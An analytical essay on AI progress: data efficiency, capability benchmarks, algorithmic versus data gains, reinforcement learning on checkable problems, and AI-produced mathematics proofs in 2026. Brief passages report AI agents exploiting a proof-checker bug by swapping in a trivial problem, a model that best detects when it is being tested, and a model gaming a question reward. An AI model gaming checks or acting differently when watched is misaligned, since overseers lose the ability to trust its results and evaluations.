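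The useful comparison for forecasting when text will run out is between the size of training sets and the remaining stock of text. The amount of experience a person learns from in a lifetime doesn't help with that forecast, but it does show that much better learning methods are possible. It doesn't show whether researchers will find one soon or how much compute it would need. The post's author expects most further savings in data to require more compute for each example.

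The disagreement between Reed and Davidson depends on how many real examples a pretrained model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, compared with an adult who is new to it. The 165,000-fold ratio doesn't measure this, because models train on nearly all of that text before they start learning the job. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill suggests that the gap is still large, while the 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text suggests that developers haven't tried very hard to close it.

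AI may not need to learn as efficiently as people. The post's author agrees with Patel that inefficient learning can still be economically worthwhile, and thinks AI could automate jobs quickly even if it kept learning 100 times less efficiently than people. People would keep an advantage where the work changes faster than anyone can collect data and retrain the model, or where there is too little work to justify the cost of training.

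## What has driven the gains: compute, algorithms or data

AI models still need far more examples than people do, but they have improved quickly. Bigger training runs, better algorithms and better data could each explain this improvement. A shortage of data matters more if better data caused most of it.

### How fast AI has improved

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Indexes of this kind estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question or test, and assume that

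chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty, and a measures how sharply success depends on ability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Another unit of ability raises that to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The index can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

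On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that record as above the earlier trend for reasoning models (models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer). The gain was 20 points in a year, compared with a trend of 16.6. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

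METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

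It is hard to say whether task length kept growing that fast in 2026, because the test tasks became too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so they can't distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do two weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding capabilities harder to measure even as they rose quickly.

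Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index that includes its unreleased models. METR fitted a trend of 29 points a year to those scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and thinks they fit equally well with one large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump might not happen again.

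AI progress sped up in 2024 and has at least kept that pace since, but the speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several possible trends on four measures. Progress had clearly accelerated on three: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On all three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

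The exception was WeirdML, where scores rose at a constant rate. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for this kind of setup, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can score answers automatically and have worked hard to improve models' performance. Reed would expect this pattern if models get better mainly at what they practise.

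### Saturation, and what a rising score can't show

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models and leave them little room to improve. This happens because, under the formula above, the same gain in ability that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% raises a stronger model's score only from 95% to 98%, and noise can easily hide a difference that small.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with its margin of error. To be cautious about how finely a large test can separate models, they treated 10,000 questions as if there were only 100. Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the 2-point gap means very little, and the test gets a saturation score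 of 0.78 out of 1. If the fifth-best model scored 82%, the saturation score would be 0.01.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only eight benchmarks did so. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than tests written by crowd workers. A high saturation score doesn't always mean that models have solved a test. If five companies had equally good models, their scores would also cluster tightly, even around 40%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

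Combining benchmarks helps because new, harder tests can replace the saturated ones. But the points on the combined scale aren't a natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 174 doesn't mean a model is 16% more capable. Nobody can tell from the score alone which jobs the model has learned to do.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee an equal gain in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So where benchmarks imply that a model can handle a week of work, people at these companies may be getting reliable results only on tasks that take about an hour. Some of the gap could come from which tasks employees choose to give to AI. But Naam also found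 that the gap was widening, so at least some of the growth in measured task length isn't carrying over to the companies' own work.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually assume that

C = A × T

where T is the compute used to train a model and C is its "effective compute", the amount that a model built with older methods would have needed to do as well. A is then just C divided by T. Nobody observes A directly, so it absorbs every improvement that the amount of compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth left over after they account for workers and machines.

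*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Two years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 36, so a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 2.8 × 10^24.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute a model needs to reach a given loss in predicting text fell about threefold a year, or ninefold over two years. Benchmark scores also reflect what a model learns after pretraining, which could explain some of the difference.

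To divide the credit, we also need to know how fast training compute has grown. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that it has grown about 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to split them by their logarithms. With sixfold algorithmic progress, the share from algorithms is ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4.3), or 55%. The table shows how much this share depends on the two growth rates.

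| Algorithmic progress | Training compute grows 4.3-fold a year | Training compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 43% | 61% |
| Sixfold a year | 55% | 72% |

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% or 80% of overall progress, and that larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. That split is plausible if training runs have grown more slowly than outsiders thought.

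### Anthropic's smaller training runs

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had assumed far more.

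The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. For comparison, the highest figure in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is also an outside estimate, so it could be too high as well.

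Compute still matters. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. Some of that pays for answering customers, but a lot also goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is why Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

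Discovering a better algorithm also takes compute. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed for the final training run tenfold may have taken thousands of experimental runs to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, the paper concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically.

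### The dispute over perplexity

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that AI companies use perplexity to set common limits on how quickly they advance. Perplexity is attractive because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that no test has revealed yet.

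Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, but thinks it would make a poor limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his essay from a Chinese technology outlet, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
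| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose another 27 points and the loss fell a lot. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

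He also thinks a limit on loss would be too easy to evade. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could easily make it look worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining or using a different training objective. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Making a model look worse on a capability index would require selling a worse product or lying.

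Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to the limit by using smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which could train models to optimise for scores. An automated audit of four models that Anthropic put through the same later training found less misaligned behaviour in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting when it was being tested, so its lower score may not reflect better behaviour.

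Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's loss curve, even though they came almost three years apart. So nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 seems to have come from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. That progress is hard to explain by pretraining on more human text alone.

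Then pretraining improved again. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. The decline in Anthropic's loss sped up much less. The figures in 机器之心 imply that it fell by 0.063 in the 37 months up to April 2026, and by another 0.025 in the following seven months. That is about twice the earlier pace, but the comparison probably overstates the change, because the last point is an unreleased model and the earlier ones are mostly released models.

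gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a mundane explanation for OpenAI's bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the extra computing capacity it had gained in the meantime. If so, the steep fall is partly a company catching up with where it would otherwise have been, and it may not last. Better algorithms and more compute would also share the credit in proportions that the curve can't reveal.

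Capability indexes didn't bend nearly as sharply in 2026 as OpenAI's loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so two models with the same loss can gain very different amounts from extra time to think.

Another possible source of the gains is the compute that a model uses to answer. Longer reasoning became common at the same time as heavier reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer and more expensive answers aren't the main explanation. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks has doubled faster than the length of the tasks they can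 do.

### Algorithms that need scale

Under the formula C = A × T, a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same amount whether the training run is large or small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some of the most important algorithms, the multiplier changes with the size of the run.

The clearest example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises results in which an LSTM needed 6 times as much compute to match a transformer in runs of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubled the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would have needed 91 times as much compute at the scale people were using when the transformer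 appeared in 2017.

The transformer improved efficiency sixfold for a researcher limited to 10^15 operations. The remaining factor of 15 came from using the transformer with more compute, but the standard method would count all of it as algorithmic progress.

The other major example is the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should train smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, of which these two changes account for 1,309-fold, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they measured contributes a factor of about 2.6. They also found that measured progress depends on which older method they used for comparison, so it could look unlimited against one method and nonexistent against another.

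The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. It allowed for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, but found that they had a negligible effect in its data. The study fitted formulas to results that developers had already published. Compute and algorithms both improved over time in those results, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs and transformers directly against each other, so their evidence on this point is better, though they had to extrapolate to the scale of real models.

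Davidson worried that algorithms like these could block a software intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were looking there. While compute grew several-fold a year, they had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount, but they would have more reason if compute stopped growing.

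Kaplan's figures are some evidence that scale isn't always needed. Several Claude models advanced the frontier without reaching 10^26 operations. But Anthropic hasn't published the compute for each model, so outsiders can't check whether the better ones used more.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

The AI researchers Beren Millidge and Anson Ho argue that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Suppose, for example, that a company replaces a tenth of its web pages with clearer explanations of the same subjects and changes nothing else. The new model uses the same compute but does better on tests. In the standard formula, T hasn't changed, so the whole gain is counted in A, and the company appears to have found a better algorithm.

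If "algorithmic progress" covers everything except the size of the training run, it includes data improvements, so Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress dominates is compatible with data being the main cause of the gains.

Better data can look like a better algorithm even when researchers measure loss instead of test scores. OpenAI measured its loss on code, and Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower that loss even if the models were no better at learning. Ivanov checked open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and got similar results with each. That makes Ord's worry less serious, at least for open models. But if a developer improved all of its data, the loss would fall on every kind of text, and the gain would still look like the result of a better algorithm.

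*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* presents contrary evidence from HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which newer families of models needed less than a tenth of the compute older ones did to reach the same score. These models didn't learn from synthetic data or from stronger models' answers. The post also says that Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, is worth about a factor of two in compute by itself.

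The Muon example is fairly convincing, because a researcher can switch the method while keeping the data fixed. The HellaSwag example is less convincing, because even without synthetic data, the data could have improved in many other ways, such as through better filtering of ordinary web pages.

Patel and Han found that data contributed more than algorithms, but their experiments were small, and Gundlach's results suggest that this biased the finding toward data. If better data helps about equally at every scale, while some algorithms help mainly in large runs, small experiments will overstate data's contribution. For example, a small experiment on the transformer would have measured a sixfold advantage and missed most of its benefit, which appears in larger runs.

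### Do rivals catch up by copying data?

If rivals caught up just by copying a leading model's answers, as Patel argued in June for the Dwarkesh Podcast, open models should be able to keep pace indefinitely.

The best open reasoning models have been falling further behind the leaders, so copying the leaders' answers evidently doesn't transfer all their abilities. Ivanov estimates that these open models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index (90% confidence interval 11.6 to 14.9), compared with 16.6 for the best models overall. The four-month lag that Patel cited equals about 5.5 points at the leaders' pace. If both trends continued, the gap would grow to 8.8 points a year later, or more than six months of progress.

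Training tricks also spread more easily than Patel suggests. The post about HellaSwag lists many that open developers have published, including a variant of Muon that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. A rival can read about them without seeing a leading model's answers.

Companies can keep data secret as well as algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers what would happen if frontier companies stopped both from spreading, and concludes that smaller developers would catch up more slowly. How fast rivals catch up therefore depends largely on how much spreads, whether it is data or algorithms. A better test of which one drove the gains would be to see how far competitors fell behind if they lost access to a leading model's answers but could still read every published paper.

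### Why the credit is hard to divide

Even with perfect records, there might not be a single way to divide the gains between algorithms and data, because each can make the other more valuable. The table gives invented figures for how efficiently a company can train a model compared with its old methods.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 3 |
| New algorithm | 2 | 12 |

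Together the changes give a twelvefold gain. If the company improves its data first, the data brings a factor of 3 and the algorithm a factor of 4, so data gets 44% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If it improves the algorithm first, the algorithm brings a factor of 2 and the data a factor of 6, so data gets 72%. Both calculations are correct. Credit for the transformer's gains is hard to divide between algorithms and compute for the same reason.

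There is evidence against the simplest version of each view. OpenAI's models improved enormously while their pretraining loss barely changed, so progress hasn't depended only on absorbing more human text. Several of the best models of 2026 came from smaller training runs than outsiders expected, so progress hasn't depended only on larger runs either.

Gains from "better data" can't show whether human data is the limit, because the term covers two different things. One is filtering web pages, rewriting them with a model or keeping the successful attempts from reinforcement learning, which mostly uses compute and engineers' time. The other is buying more human work, as when a company pays hundreds of lawyers to write and explain sample contracts. An engineer would call the first an algorithmic improvement, and only the second supports the claim that AI can't advance without more from people.

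AI companies haven't published how much compute, algorithms and data each contributed to their progress. Patel puts the revenue of the whole expert-data industry at billions of dollars a year, while Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Spending is only a rough guide to importance, because an input that costs little can still be essential, as yeast is to bread. The importance of expert data depends on whether AI companies can replace experts such as lawyers with something they can make themselves. For contracts, that would require something other than a lawyer that can tell good ones from bad ones.

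## What reinforcement learning adds where answers can be checked

A program can check whether any number of proofs are valid, whereas judging a contract takes a lawyer. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see how far a model can get when people supply the problems but not the answers.

### One round of training

In one common method, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. A program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark, then adjusts the model to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

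If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The table gives the chance that a round of eight contains at least one success and one failure.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the round teaches the model anything |
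|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A problem is useful for training only while the model solves it sometimes but not always, so developers need harder problems as the model improves.

A single mark also gives the model very little information. If a proof fails at its ninth step, the first eight lose credit too, and if an attempt succeeds despite a pointless detour, the detour gains credit. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but that takes a lot of compute.

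The first successes come from pretraining. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 100-token proof once in 10^500 tries. A pretrained model that gave each correct token a probability of 95% would write it about once in 170 tries. Most theorems have many valid proofs, but far too few to give the random model a realistic chance of finding one.

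Training can then work up to problems that were out of reach at the start. Suppose a theorem follows from three lemmas (smaller results), and the model can prove each of them 1% of the time. It would prove the theorem about once in a million attempts, so practising on the theorem itself is hopeless. But if it practises on the lemmas until it proves each one half the time, it will prove the theorem one time in eight. A person or a model has to come up with the lemmas first.

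### Why AlphaZero didn't need human games

AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games. This worked because when two copies of the same network play each other, one usually wins, however badly both play. The opponent improves along with the network, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. A chess position also has only a few dozen legal moves, far fewer than the tokens a language model chooses from.

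DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped that stage and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In Go, human data helped at the start but turned out not to be necessary.

Unlike a game, theorem proving has no opponent to beat, and two systems writing random strings of symbols would both fail to prove a theorem. A system could instead derive endless true statements from the axioms, but nearly all of them would be as dull as 1,234 + 1 = 1,235. Human mathematicians have supplied the first successful proofs and decided which theorems are worth proving. Even AlphaProof began with human-written proofs.

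### Does the training create ability?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They think it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally after pretraining. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Imagine a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Afterwards it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

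| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| One attempt, after training | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 256 attempts, before training | almost 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 256 attempts, after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks almost three times as good as the untrained one. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solves both problems, but the trained one solves only A. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

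Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Across mathematics, coding and questions about images, the trained models did better than their base models when both had a few attempts, but worse when both had many. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

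Lucky guesses could explain some of this. In one competition every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems, so guessing isn't the whole explanation.

More fundamentally, whether a model can solve a problem depends on k, the number of attempts it is allowed. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained model would eventually write any proof. If a model would need 10^50 attempts to solve a problem and training reduces that to ten, it seems unreasonable to say that the model could already solve the problem before training.

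The main reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) from the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code, and took steps to keep it from settling on a few approaches. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. However, the original model had already learned from a much larger reasoning model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do after pretraining alone.

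Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model some invented rules for changing strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one rule after another. The model learned to combine pairs of rules it hadn't seen together, and then to handle longer chains than any in its training. It learned neither skill when it trained on the same data by predicting the next token. Similarly, the small models in the experiments on specialists' knowledge often couldn't connect two facts they knew.

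*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. It used invented problems, so the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if the practice problems were slightly beyond the model's existing ability. It also helped the model apply a skill in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. So reinforcement learning seems able to take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining, but only from a starting point that pretraining provides.

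All these experiments tested models much smaller than the leading ones on problems that people had already solved. Open problems are a harder test because their solutions cannot be in the training data.

### Mathematics in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. But he thought AI still wasn't better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if it were, it would have produced far more results, given its speed.

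Two months later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. An average result took about as much compute as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

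That autumn OpenAI's internal model also solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations' solutions always behave well, or whether the flow in some tiny part of a fluid could become infinitely fast. The model proved that it could. Genewein and colleagues say the result concerns the "forced" problem, in which something outside the fluid pushes on it. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

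The third was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A formula gives roughly how many primes lie below any number x, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some trivial ones, these zeros lie in a vertical strip where the horizontal coordinate (the "real part") runs from 0 to 1. Riemann proposed that all the zeros in the strip lie exactly on its centre line, at 1/2.

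AI reached the proof in stages. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where Riemann said, up from 41.6%. The October release from OpenAI included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing region at the edge of the strip. The result limits the error in the formula to roughly x^(7/8). For the primes below 10^24, the error is at most about 10^21. The full hypothesis lowers that limit to about 10^12.

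*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who wrote on November 20 that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. Besides posing the question, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

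In the experiment where AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker, one agent swapped its problem for a trivial one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out that kind of trick within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in a standard library that experts had already vetted. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

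The proof is so long that lucky guessing is unlikely to explain it. If a model wrote all 17 million lines in one go, with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in each, it would produce a flawless proof only once in about 24 million tries. With a checker, a model can find and fix each mistake before continuing. Checkable answers therefore help both during training and when the trained model is in use. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the success came from each, or from Alpöge and the other people who guided the models.

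Late in 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had described the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists as a crude measure, and the same is true of this count. Famous problems also attract the most effort from AI companies, so the 32 probably overstate how much of mathematics as a whole AI can now do, though no plausible correction would make the total normal for six months.

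### New ideas or new combinations?

Many of these proofs combine ideas that people had already published. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics, and he and a few colleagues had used it in unexpected places. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

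The 7/8 result is similar. The 199-page paper includes a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a mathematician who said no one had imagined proving the result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. So combining known methods can produce results that experts thought were out of reach.

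OpenAI's model settled one open problem by avoiding the route people had been trying. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition. Finding a way around that obstacle took more than a literature search, although the proof still uses concepts that people invented.

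Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models with so much knowledge weren't making discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models now make such discoveries in mathematics, which is good evidence that human text contained far more than its writers had noticed, and that models needed practice and computation to extract it.

### Counterexamples and good questions

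Patel also wrote in November that AI's progress had skewed towards parts of mathematics that rely heavily on checking, "like finding counterexamples (rather than coming up with new theories, say)". To disprove a claim about all numbers, a model needs to find only one number for which the claim is false. It can try a huge range of candidates, and checking each one may be easy.

The part of this remark about counterexamples seems to be wrong. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Gowers had already noted in August that models could also prove difficult statements. The impression may have come from a result in May, when AI disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points.

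The half about new theories is harder to dismiss, because lists of open problems contain only questions that people have already asked. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, makes this the centre of his objection. His argument runs as follows:

1. Machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work.
2. Proof is now going the same way.
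3. But there are far too many possible statements to consider them all. Even a machine that proved one every microsecond would almost never reach one that matters.
4. So progress depends on finding good questions without looking at most of the bad ones, and sometimes on inventing a new field in which to ask them.
5. There is very little evidence that AI can do either.

Ord's best examples are new fields of mathematics, such as the geometry of curved space and of more than three dimensions. He says someone could have explained the basic ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Being better at proving theorems wouldn't obviously have helped, because there was nothing to prove about these concepts until they existed.

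He also tries to measure how much of the work goes into posing a question. If writing down a theorem takes 200 bits, the matching yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds at most one. But bits are a poor measure of effort, since the answer to Riemann's question was also one bit and took 167 years to find.

Ord wrote in August, before the October release and the Riemann proof, but those results don't really answer his point, because people had posed the problems. Long proofs do require a model to choose lemmas, which are small questions of its own, and the final proof shows whether it chose well. This gives the model practice at asking questions that help with a known goal, but not at choosing the goal.

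He thinks AI may yet learn to choose goals, and that this could happen very quickly. He attributes the gap to the lack of good training data on asking questions and the lack of a reliable way to score them. A developer could reward questions whose answers are useful in many later proofs. For example, four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the 7/8 result. But a model could easily game that score by posing a dull question and then writing proofs that use the answer unnecessarily.

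### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them was only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The mathematician Bill Thurston had made a similar point earlier: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves" (quoted in Bessis, 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*).

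The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand why. Alpöge tried to turn the proof into something a person could read, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

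This is an example of Goodhart's law, but a better checker wouldn't help, because the checker already works perfectly. When only people wrote proofs, a proof of a famous conjecture nearly always brought new understanding, because somebody had to understand the problem to solve it. Proofs were a good sign of understanding until a system could produce them without giving people any.

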